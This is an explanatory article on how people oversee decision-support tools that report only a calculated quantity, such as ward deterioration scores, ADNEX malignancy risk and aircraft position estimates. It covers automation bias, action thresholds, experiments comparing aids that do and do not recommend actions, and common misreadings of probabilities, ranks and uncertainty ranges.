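# Human oversight of AI tools that report a calculated quantity and recommend nothing

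## What does a person oversee when a tool gives only a number?

Many decision-support tools calculate a number without recommending an action. A hospital computer puts a patient's risk of collapse at 18%. A navigation system estimates an aircraft's position to within a fraction of a mile. A screening program in a child-protection office scores a new referral from 1 to 20. The nurse, the pilot or the social worker then decides what to do. Whether they oversee anything depends on what they do with the number.

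A *quantity-only output* is a calculated number (a probability, a score or an estimate) that a tool shows without advising the user what to do. A *recommendation* names an action or option for the user to take. The *operator* is the person who receives the output and is responsible for the decision.

Some of these numbers are probabilities. ADNEX, a statistical model for women with an ovarian tumour, estimates before surgery how likely the tumour is to be malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a running example. A surgeon at a cancer centre can consult the percentage when choosing between an advanced and a conservative operation, and a doctor elsewhere can consult it when considering a referral.

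Other tools give a rank or a band. eCARTv5, an early-warning model for hospital wards, estimates the probability that a patient will soon die on the ward or move to intensive care. The software then rescales that probability to a score from 0 to 100, which looks like a percentage but isn't one. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested the model on about 1.77 million past hospital stays. Death or a transfer to intensive care followed within 24 hours for 14.2% of scores at 97 or above and 9.0% of scores at 93 or above.

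Scales also differ between products. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six ward scores across 362,926 stays at one American health system, using high-risk thresholds that gave similar rates of false alarms. The threshold was 97 on eCARTv5, 54 on the Epic Deterioration Index, 7 on the National Early Warning Score and 24 on the Rothman Index, where lower scores mean higher risk. Depending on the score, 14.5% to 23.3% of readings beyond the threshold were followed by deterioration. The highest rate was for eCARTv5, so a score of 97 or above went with a risk of 23.3% in this study and 14.2% in the other, which sampled readings differently.

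A physical estimate gives the current state of something, with a margin of error. An airliner's flight management computer combines data from satellites, radio beacons and motion sensors to estimate the aircraft's position. On many aircraft, the crew can also call up a radius around that estimate within which the true position should lie 95% of the time. If the radius is 0.3 nautical miles and a ridge stands 0.2 miles to the left of the planned track, the pilots must decide what to do without advice from the display.

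Designers can turn a number into advice just by adding a cut-off or a colour. For example, *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* adds amber and red alerts to a unitless risk score.

### Where these tools stop

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the usual framework for this subject, divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. On a hospital ward, a monitor that records pulse and breathing acquires information, and software that turns those readings into a risk analyses it. Software that proposes calling the emergency team selects an action, and a system that pages the team by itself carries one out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one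 system can have different levels of automation at different stages. Researchers use the term *degree of automation* for how much of the task the machine does overall.

A tool that reports only a quantity works at the analysis stage, where it may do all of the analysis but leaves the choice to a person. In practice it often gathers most of the data too. eCARTv5, for example, draws 97 variables from the patient's electronic record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' notes, and nobody on the ward assembles them. The operator therefore starts after two stages of work have been done out of sight. Parasuraman and colleagues caution that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply reduce their work. The job of someone who receives only a number is to read it, check it, combine it with other evidence and decide.

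### Reading, checking, combining

Suppose a nurse's screen shows an 18% risk of deterioration for one patient. (The tool is invented; assume that it shows a true probability and predicts the same event as eCARTv5.) To understand the number, the nurse has to know which event it refers to and over what period. Here it means that about 18 of every 100 patients with records like this one will die on the ward or go to intensive care within 24 hours. This outcome doesn't depend only on the patient's condition, because a transfer to intensive care also depends on what doctors decide and whether a bed is free.

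Checking is harder, because a single outcome can hardly show that a probability was wrong. If the patient is fine the next day, 18% may still have been right, because 82 of every 100 such patients should be fine. A person can test the tool's *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the event happens. A tool is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns 18%, about 18% deteriorate. For the aircraft, the equivalent test is whether the true position falls inside the 95% radius about 95 times in 100. In that case, a person can also compare each estimate with the true position.

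A tool can discriminate well and still show numbers that nobody should act on, because calibration is separate from *discrimination*, the ability to give higher numbers to people who will have the event than to those who won't. When ADNEX was given one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, it assigned the higher probability to the malignant case 91% of the time. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The 91% figure would stay the same, because the order of the patients wouldn't change, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would be shown a risk below 1%.

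A nurse can check a score's inputs at the bedside but can't test its calibration, which takes hundreds of patients and their outcomes. When a current value is missing, eCARTv5 uses the last recorded one, with a 24-hour limit only for blood gases and lactate. A nurse who knows that the recorded breathing rate dates from last night, and sees the patient breathing fast now, has good reason to doubt the score.

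The operator also needs some idea of what went into the number to combine it properly with other evidence. If the tool has already counted the fast breathing, a nurse who raises the 18% because of it counts it twice. But a daughter's remark that her father "isn't himself today" is probably not in the record, so the nurse can properly use it to adjust the estimate.

### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

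*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to *commission errors*, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite available contrary evidence, and *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine's output did not indicate it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 students worked through eight simulated flights, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. About half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could err but that the gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave instructions that the instruments contradicted for another six. Students with the aid missed an average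 of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

Blind faith doesn't explain this very well, because the students underrated the aid. They put its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, and relied on it even with a perfect instrument in view. The aid also helped them overall. They handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for the students who had no aid. Automation bias is easy to overlook when a tool improves overall performance.

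Skitka's aid gave instructions, so that experiment alone can't show how people treat a bare number. A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, comes somewhat closer because its aid offered a category on a standard scale of suspicion. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms beside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. But each category on that scale has a customary follow-up, so the suggestions still implied some advice.

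With a quantity-only output, a commission error means acting on a number that is too high or too low when the chart or the patient would have revealed the error. Omission errors are less obvious because there may be no alarm to fail, only a low number. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes a tendency to take a low-risk score as active reassurance, regardless of how often the tool misses cases. An essay on nursing, *Deciding with the machine*, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system flagged nothing. It also describes a nurse who, after weeks of false alarms, dismisses sepsis alerts by reflex. She shows the opposite fault, *automation neglect*, which means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Both scenes are illustrations, not data, but they show why "trust the tool less" can't be the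 only advice.

### The action threshold

Suppose the nurse has read the 18% correctly, found nothing wrong with it and has no other evidence to add. The nurse still has to decide what to do, because the number alone doesn't determine that.

In the simplest case the nurse can act, by calling the emergency team, or wait and continue with routine observations. Let $p$ be the probability of deterioration. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm, that is, of acting on a patient who would have been fine, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, of waiting with a patient who then deteriorates. Acting goes wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Waiting goes wrong with probability $p$, and its expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is the cheaper course when

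$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP},$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so nobody has to express either in money.

Doctors know this result as the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the same formula, with $B$ as the loss from a miss and $H$ as the loss from a false alarm.

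If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/(1+9), or 10%. The patient's 18% risk is above that, so the nurse should call the team. If a miss is only three times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1+3), or 25%, and the nurse should wait. Counting the errors among 100 patients at 18% gives the same answers. Calling the team for all of them produces 82 false alarms, or 82 units of harm if each false alarm counts as one unit. Waiting with all of them produces 18 misses, which amount to 162 units if a miss is nine times as bad and 54 if it is three times as bad. Calling and waiting do equal harm when a miss is about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

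The ratio is partly a matter of fact. The harm of a miss is the part of the deterioration's harm that acting would have averted, minus the harm of acting. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider a version of this problem in which the tool predicts the same event that the treatment is meant to prevent. They derive a threshold equal to the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events that treatment prevents. Suppose a deterioration does 40 times as much harm as a needless call, so that the harm of a call is 2.5% of the harm of a deterioration. If a call prevents a quarter of deteriorations, the threshold is 10%. If it prevents a tenth of them, the threshold is 25%. Two nurses with the same values could therefore both see a risk of 18%, and the one with a quick emergency team could be right to call while the one with a slow team is right not to.

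The threshold also depends on the decision-maker's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply it by the weight the decision-maker puts on the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. Doubling that weight would raise the 10% threshold to 20%, and the same patient would fall below it.

All of this assumes the 18% is accurate. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) states the link between the threshold and the harms of wrong decisions for a perfectly calibrated predictor. If only 8% of the patients shown as "18%" really deteriorate, a nurse with a 10% threshold will call the team for all of them when waiting would have been better.

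A person usually has other choices besides acting and waiting. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can also order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat at once above the upper one. The nurse's test may simply be taking the vital signs again, which also checks the number.

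The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a person's threshold how they weigh the harm of a missed case against that of an unnecessary procedure. A man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues note that experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each necessary one. When clinicians from several countries discussed thresholds, theirs ranged from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 needless operations for each necessary one, to 40%, which means accepting up to 1.5. If a woman had an 18% risk of malignancy, a surgeon with a 5% threshold would choose the advanced operation and a surgeon with a 40% threshold would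 choose the conservative one, even if both read the number correctly.

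## Does leaving out the recommendation make people more careful?

One argument for tools that give only a number is that they keep people thinking. A nurse whose screen shows "call the emergency team" can just do it, but one who sees only "18%" still has to work out what to do, and may take a proper look at the patient first. If this is right, people should catch more of a tool's errors when it gives no advice.

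To test the idea, researchers build two versions of an aid, one that recommends an action and one that doesn't, and make both sometimes wrong. The results are mixed. A wrong aid misled pilots less when it gave no advice. Engineering students made about as many errors with or without advice. Students given calculated scores checked them slightly better without advice, but made worse choices. Most of the aids named a problem instead of giving a quantity, so it's unclear how far the results apply to something like a risk score.

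### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the tail, and the pilot's best response depends on which has iced up. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder tested two aids for this problem. A status display showed the pilot where the ice was, and a command display also showed what to do about it.

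Nine pilots had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had no aid. Each of the 27 flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Across approaches, the experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was in use.

Both the status display and the command display helped pilots when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they made commission errors, following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Performance dropped more with the command display, and more still in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

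This is good evidence that advice makes an aid's errors more harmful, though nine pilots is a small group. It is much weaker evidence that people are careful without advice, because on the approaches where the aid was wrong, the pilots with a status display would have done better with the aid switched off.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 with simulated military command decisions, according to Manzey and colleagues. The 2007 study compared an aid that only supplied information with three that supported the decision itself. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate than they were without an aid, and the drop was largest when the aid singled out one best option.

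### An aid that only diagnosed

Manzey and colleagues expected their own experiment to show the same thing. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a part failed, for example a valve that leaked or stuck open. The student then had to identify the fault, pick the matching repair from a menu and control the affected system by hand for the minute the repair took. Meanwhile, the student had to log carbon dioxide readings and respond to an icon that popped up at random.

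Fourteen students did all of this without help. Another 14 had an aid that identified the fault but did nothing more. A third group's aid also listed the actions to take, and a fourth group's aid carried them out once the student confirmed. Everyone could check a diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow readings and graphs, and for most faults two to four readings were enough to tell whether it was right. The experimenters warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

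The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one. Six of the 14 students (42.9%) whose aid only diagnosed faults followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven of the 14 (50%) who also received advice and five of the 14 (35.7%) whose aid carried out the actions. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got this fault wrong.

So people do make commission errors with an aid that recommends nothing. The groups were too small to show that the recommendation made no difference. Six errors among 14 people are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds. In earlier experiments by the same laboratory, with aids that both diagnosed and advised, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%, so one extra error among 14 people means little.

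The students' times are no evidence of extra care either. Those whose aid only diagnosed faults took an average of 28.3 seconds to identify one, and those who also got advice took 28.5. Students whose aid would carry out the repair plan took 20.9 seconds and skipped more of the checks on the most complicated faults. In this experiment, people checked less when the aid would carry out the repair for them, but not when it only recommended actions.

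In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, by contrast, people whose aid would act unless they vetoed it spent more time cross-checking than people whose aid only advised. But the veto came with a fixed waiting period, so the veto group couldn't save time by agreeing quickly. Manzey and colleagues cite this difference in time pressure as one reason the result is hard to interpret.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. These 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. In a second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated aid, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked each student what they had seen. Of the 11 students who had followed a wrong diagnosis this time, six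 hadn't made all the necessary checks, four had opened all the readings but couldn't report them correctly, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway.

If people can look at the evidence without taking it in, removing the recommendation doesn't obviously help, because they can check a diagnosis or a number just as superficially as a piece of advice. Having seen the aid fail seems to help more. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once before.

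This result may not apply to aids that report a number. Each fault in the simulation had its own repair, so a student who accepted the aid's diagnosis had very little left to decide. With a risk of 18%, someone still has to choose the threshold for acting, as the nurse's case showed.

### Eighteen experiments together

Single experiments of this size can't settle much, so in 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 of them, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They were looking for a trade-off in which more automation helps people while it works but hurts them more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is short for degree of automation) that this trade-off is called the lumberjack effect because the higher trees are, the harder they fall.

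The experiments measured very different things, from decision accuracy to seconds of delay, so the researchers reduced each one to rankings. They ranked the aids in an experiment from least to most automated, ranked people's performance with them from worst to best, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The measure is Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of aids. Let $C$ be the number of pairs in which people did better with the more automated aid and $D$ the number in which they did worse. Let $N_A$ be the number of pairs that differ in automation and $N_P$ the number that differ in performance. Then

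$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{N_A\,N_P}}.$$

A value of +1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it got worse with every step. In the life-support experiment, for example, when the students went back to working entirely by hand, those whose aid had only diagnosed did about as well as those whose aid had also advised, and those whose aid had carried out the actions did worse. The three aids form three pairs. One pair is tied, and in the other two, performance was worse after using the more automated aid, so $\tau = -2/\sqrt{3 \times 2}$, or about −0.82.

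On average, more automation went with better routine performance while the automation worked (+0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance after it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34 across nine). More automation also went with lower workload (−0.24) and poorer *situation awareness* (−0.29), which roughly means knowing what state the system is in. The averages show a trade-off, but the experiments often disagreed. Three of the nine breakdown experiments showed practically no relationship, and one showed the opposite.

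Onnasch and colleagues then picked out six experiments that had compared aids that analyse information with aids that select an action. For these six, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They concluded that automation is most likely to have negative effects once it moves from analysing information to selecting an action. A tool that reports only a quantity does not select an action, so this looks like strong support for leaving out the recommendation.

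The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the average of −0.82 and −1, which come from the only two of the six experiments that measured how people coped after a breakdown. The −0.82 is from the life-support experiment, where the drop came from the aid that carried out the actions. Students who had received recommendations did no worse than students who had received only diagnoses. That result is about handing over the execution of a task, so it isn't evidence against giving advice.

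In these figures, "failure" means that the aid stopped working altogether and people had to do its job by hand. The equivalent on a hospital ward would be a day when the risk score is unavailable. The meta-analysis counted the errors people make by following wrong output as signs of poor situation awareness, not as failures of the aid, so the −0.90 doesn't show whether a hospital's nurses would catch a wrong score.

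Onnasch and colleagues treated any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie, because so few of the original papers reported effect sizes. The correlations therefore show how consistently performance rose or fell with automation, but not how much it changed.

### Calculated scores, with and without advice

None of the aids described so far reported a quantity. The icing display gave a location, and the life-support aid gave the name of a fault. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) used calculated scores in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They varied the scores and the advice separately, which they believe nobody had done before.

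In one experiment, 142 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a search mission. Each vehicle had values for how long it would take to reach the area, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. Lower was better on all three. The weight of each value depended on the mission, for example 45% for time, 45% for detection and 10% for fuel. Conditions on the route, such as traffic, could raise or lower a vehicle's values. The map also showed conditions off the route, which were irrelevant. The students had 60 seconds to choose.

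One group had only the map and the weights and did the sums themselves. A second group also saw bars showing the score the software had calculated for each vehicle. A third group saw the same bars, plus which conditions the software had counted and how much each had added to or taken away from the score. Every student did 60 missions in which the software marked one vehicle as its recommendation and 60 in which it recommended nothing. In the missions without a recommendation, the second and third groups saw a quantity-only output.

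The software made mistakes. To use invented figures, if a vehicle's time was 30 and traffic on its route added 10, but the software left out the traffic, the bar would show 30 instead of 40. On 17.5% of missions the errors were large enough to make the software favour the wrong vehicle, and on some others they were too small to do so. After each choice, the students who had seen scores also had to judge whether the information was accurate.

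Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. They also decided faster with a recommendation, taking 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4. But without a recommendation, they were slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate (94% against 93%). Over 60 missions, the recommendation led to two or three more correct choices and less than one additional wrong judgement about the software's accuracy.

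The scores measurably improved students' choices only when they came with a recommendation. Students who saw both chose correctly on 91% of missions, reliably more often than students who saw the recommendation alone. Students who saw scores without a recommendation chose correctly on 86% of missions, which was not measurably better than students who worked everything out from the map. The students with scores alone also took longer than the map group, at 18.9 seconds on average, and reported a higher workload.

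Gegoff and colleagues tested directly whether the benefit of the scores depended on the recommendation and found no reliable difference. The benefit was statistically significant with a recommendation but not without one, and that isn't enough to show that scores help only when advice comes with them.

This experiment offers evidence for both sides. The case for leaving out advice is that people looked harder at the numbers when they had to rely on them, and the higher workload fits this. But the extra scrutiny was tiny, and their choices were worse. The students who received recommendations didn't simply follow them. Following every one would have made them right 82.5% of the time, but they averaged 89%, so they must have rejected a good share of the wrong ones. The overall pattern resembles Skitka's, where the aid improved total performance but also introduced new errors.

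How to weigh this depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm its errors do. In the experiment, every wrong choice counted the same, and the software was right more than four times out of five. If the tool's few errors are the ones that kill people, a small gain in spotting them could matter more than a larger gain in routine accuracy.

The task also favoured advice more than many real decisions do. The mission fixed the weights, so there was one right answer, and the recommendation only finished a calculation the software had started. A risk of deterioration has no such fixed weights, so a recommendation based on it would have to assume someone's threshold for acting.

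On the other hand, the experiment may have understated how much recommendations reduce people's attention. The students had to judge the software's accuracy after every mission and learned at once whether they were right. Both would keep people checking, with or without a recommendation, and few workplaces do either. The students were also beginners, as Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge.

### Do professionals show the trade-off?

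The same complaint applies to most of this research. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, found that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used anyone other than students. These were the icing experiment with airline pilots, one with air traffic controllers, and two with military personnel, who worked on tasks outside their expertise in one and on a futuristic task in the other.

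These four give little support to the trade-off. The controllers' results showed no relationship with the degree of automation on any measure. In one of the military experiments, more automation went with worse routine performance. The meta-analysis includes the pilots only for routine performance, where more automation helped, so its failure figures leave out the harm done when the icing displays were wrong.

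Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported their own experiment. Licensed nuclear operators, in their normal crews, ran test procedures on the pressure relief system in a simulator of a complete power plant. They worked with software that supported the procedure, at one manual level and three levels of increasing automation. If the trade-off held, more automation should have reduced workload, but also situation awareness and performance when something failed. Workload and failure performance did not change detectably, and situation awareness improved as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the trade-off has "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

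Wickens and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied that the experiment hadn't tested their claim. Their most important objection was that the simulated failure was a valve in the plant that didn't close, while the software kept working. The trade-off is about what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong output. It would not be surprising if a more automated aid that works properly helped a crew deal with a stuck valve. This objection seems decisive, at least on the question of whether operators can catch a tool's errors.

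They also object that the study did not measure routine performance. Without that measure, it cannot show a trade-off, because it does not reveal whether the crews gained anything that they might later have lost.

The argument about situation awareness is less one-sided. The researchers measured it by asking the crews how important various readings were in the current situation. Wickens and colleagues reply that an operator can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and that the questions partly tested general knowledge of the plant. This objection is fair, but the same crews worked at different levels of automation and presumably knew the plant equally well each time, so general knowledge alone doesn't explain why their answers improved.

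The crews' ratings of how out of touch they felt with what the system was doing fitted the trade-off's predictions, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning put more weight on the performance measures, which showed no such effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that such ratings are open to question, but think that these deserved more weight because they addressed the issue most directly. Crews can feel out of touch without performing badly, though the feeling could be an early warning of poor performance.

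Finally, the experiment had only eight crews in each arm, so it could have missed a real effect on workload or failure performance. The small sample less easily explains why situation awareness changed in the opposite direction to the prediction. That effect was large in Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier summary of their nuclear data.

Wickens and colleagues agree that the meta-analysis included too few professionals, and they call it an open question whether the trade-off exists in places like nuclear control rooms. The dispute applies even less directly to quantity-only tools, because the software in the simulator supported the steps of a procedure and didn't give the crew an estimate to interpret.

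### Newer experiments

A more recent paper, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, still lists whether an aid advises or only diagnoses as one of four factors that affect how much people depend on it. The other three are how reliable the aid is, how difficult the problem is, and how well people can understand what the aid is doing. The paper's experiments concern those three, and all of them use an aid that advises.

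*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared aids that differed more from each other. In the study, 204 students watched a simulated air traffic sector for aircraft that would come too close together. For half of the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and the student judged which ones needed action. For the other half, the software both found and resolved the conflicts. Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts, without any warning.

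The students whose software only highlighted aircraft resolved the conflicts it missed faster than those whose software acted for them. This matters for quantity-only tools because silent misses can lead to omission errors. But since the more automated software took the action itself, the experiment can't separate the effect of advice from the effect of having nothing to do.

In a closer test, reported in *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots decided where to land when they couldn't reach their destination. All versions of the system listed nearby airports with the flying time to each and the fuel that would be left on arrival, which are true quantities, along with weather and runway information. One version recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another recommended none but highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway,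 in yellow or red throughout the flight. A third combined the two, and a fourth had no AI.

The pilots who had the highlights throughout the flight thought more about matters that the system didn't cover, and they decided faster when the highlights came with recommendations. Their comments suggested that they wanted help gathering information quickly more than they wanted to be told where to go. Zhang and colleagues had also predicted that highlights alone would lead to less over-reliance than recommendations, but they don't list this among their main conclusions.

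The highlights are also a step towards advice, because a red mark on a runway means that something is wrong with it. A better test would give one group of professionals only the numbers and another group the same numbers with a recommendation, and both groups would sometimes get wrong information. The experiment with uncrewed vehicles came closest to this design, but its participants were students.

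## How do people misread the number?

A person can misread a correct number. If a nurse takes an 18% risk of deterioration to mean that the patient is only mildly unwell, the tool has made no error, so checking it won't reveal the mistake.

Training does not reliably prevent these misreadings. Doctors and surgeons often ignore how rare a disease is, and weather forecasters and emergency managers have mistaken charts of probability for charts of amount. For other misreadings, such as those that decimal places encourage, the evidence comes from students and the public.

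### A percentage of what?

A probability for a single event is given without its *reference class*, the set of cases among which the event happens that often. For a "30% chance of rain tomorrow", the class is days with weather like today's, three in ten of which are followed by a day with at least a trace of rain. The forecast doesn't include this information, so listeners have to supply a class of their own.

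*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 750 people in five cities about what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. They could answer that it would rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the New Yorkers correctly chose days, compared with only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. In those four cities, people most often chose "30% of the time" as the best answer and the correct answer as the worst.

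People had learned little from years of hearing such forecasts. American media had carried rain probabilities since 1965 and Dutch media since 1975, while Greek media didn't carry them. Among the European cities, longer exposure did not go with better understanding. Individuals who had lived with the forecasts for more of their lives understood them only slightly better (a correlation of 0.2). A dry day should count against the "time" and "region" readings, since both imply that it will certainly rain at some point or somewhere, but a listener can easily put it down to a bad forecast.

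The misreading did not change people's plans much. People who understood the forecast said, on average, that they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand if the chance of rain reached 55.9%. The average was 53.5% for those who chose "time" and 50.6% for those who chose "region".

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. They seemed less anxious once he described the risk as three to five patients in ten.

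American students have trouble with rain forecasts too. In *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, Begley reports that the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues questioned 450 of them, and that Joslyn estimated only about half the population knows the correct meaning. The evidence about professionals is anecdotal. A scientist at the Dutch weather institute told Gigerenzer and colleagues that even meteorologists sometimes gave the "time" or "region" answer. The institute's website explained the percentages partly as the forecaster's certainty and partly as the number of regions that would get rain.

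### A top score that usually means no

Scores and ranks show where a case stands among other cases, but people may read them as the chance that something will happen. On a scale from 1 to 20, like the child-protection office's, a score of 20 looks like a 100% chance and a score of 10 looks like 50%.

Suppose a tool ranks 10,000 cases by risk and divides them into 20 equal groups. The outcome it predicts happens in 400 of the cases, or 4%. The figures below don't describe any real tool.

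| Score | Cases | Cases with the outcome | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 500 | 120 | 24% |
| 10 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| All scores | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

This tool ranks cases well. A case with a score of 20, the highest possible, is six times as likely as the average case to have the outcome, and 60 times as likely as a case with a score of 1. Even so, 380 of the 500 cases that score 20 never have the outcome. The other 120 do, but 70% of the 400 cases with the outcome have lower scores.

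The same is true of real scores. For example, most near-maximum eCARTv5 readings were not followed by death or transfer to intensive care within a day.

The steps on a ranking scale are also uneven. On an IQ test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, someone at the 50th percentile scores 100 and someone at the 60th scores about 104. The 90th percentile is about 119 and the 99th about 135. Nine percentile points at the top cover about four times as many IQ points as ten percentile points in the middle. Even third-year psychology students make systematic errors when comparing percentiles with IQ scores.

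Replacing the number with a coloured band can make misreading more likely, because people may not agree on the order of the colours. The review *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) describes a test of the colours that the United States once used for terrorism alerts. When asked to rank them from most to least threatening, 57.8% of participants gave an order that conflicted with the official one. People usually take red to mean the greatest danger, but they agree little about the other colours.

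*Design and user experience testing of a polygenic score report* found that, of the different ways to present a genetic risk, prospective users most often recognised and understood percentiles and verbal categories. But someone can understand that a score at the 95th percentile is higher than 95% of people's scores and still not know the risk. If a disease affects 2% of people, the risk at the 95th percentile might be only 4%.

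None of these studies tested operators on a score they used at work, so the studies can't show how often a nurse or social worker makes this mistake.

### A range that turns into a fact

Most forecasts don't show their uncertainty. A forecast high of 53 degrees Fahrenheit is the middle of a range of possible temperatures, perhaps 49 to 56, as Joslyn explains in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). Even when a forecast shows the range, some people don't realise that they are looking at one.

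*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes an experiment, published in 2013, in which Savelli and Joslyn discovered by accident that people can mistake an uncertainty range for a definite forecast. They showed participants a single best forecast for the day's high and another for the night's low. A bracket around each marked the range that should contain the actual temperature 80% of the time, and a prominent key explained every number. When the researchers asked for the most likely temperatures, 36% of participants gave the top of the bracket as the daytime high and the bottom as the night-time low. These participants thought the bracket showed how much the temperature would change between day and night.

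The researchers tried to fix the graphic by using broken lines, blurring the ends of the bar, turning the bracket round and putting the key inside the forecast. They also drew a separate line from the daytime high to the night-time low, so that nobody would need the bracket for that purpose. People kept making the mistake at about the same rate. Some made it even when the forecast was a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, although they had to do a calculation to reach the wrong answer. When the researchers gave the same information in words and numbers without a picture, 94% of people identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

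Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found that poor number skills explained only part of the error, and that removing the graphic eliminated it. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* proposes that people read the forecast as definite because one outcome is easier to think about than several with different probabilities. Habit probably contributes too, since weather websites often show daytime highs and night-time lows and people expect to see them.

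The evidence is less clear on how much the error harms decisions. The review reports that the error led people to make worse choices about heat and freeze warnings, but also that people shown the bracket decided as well as people shown the text version. Both could be true if too few people misread the bracket, or their mistakes were too small, to shift the average.

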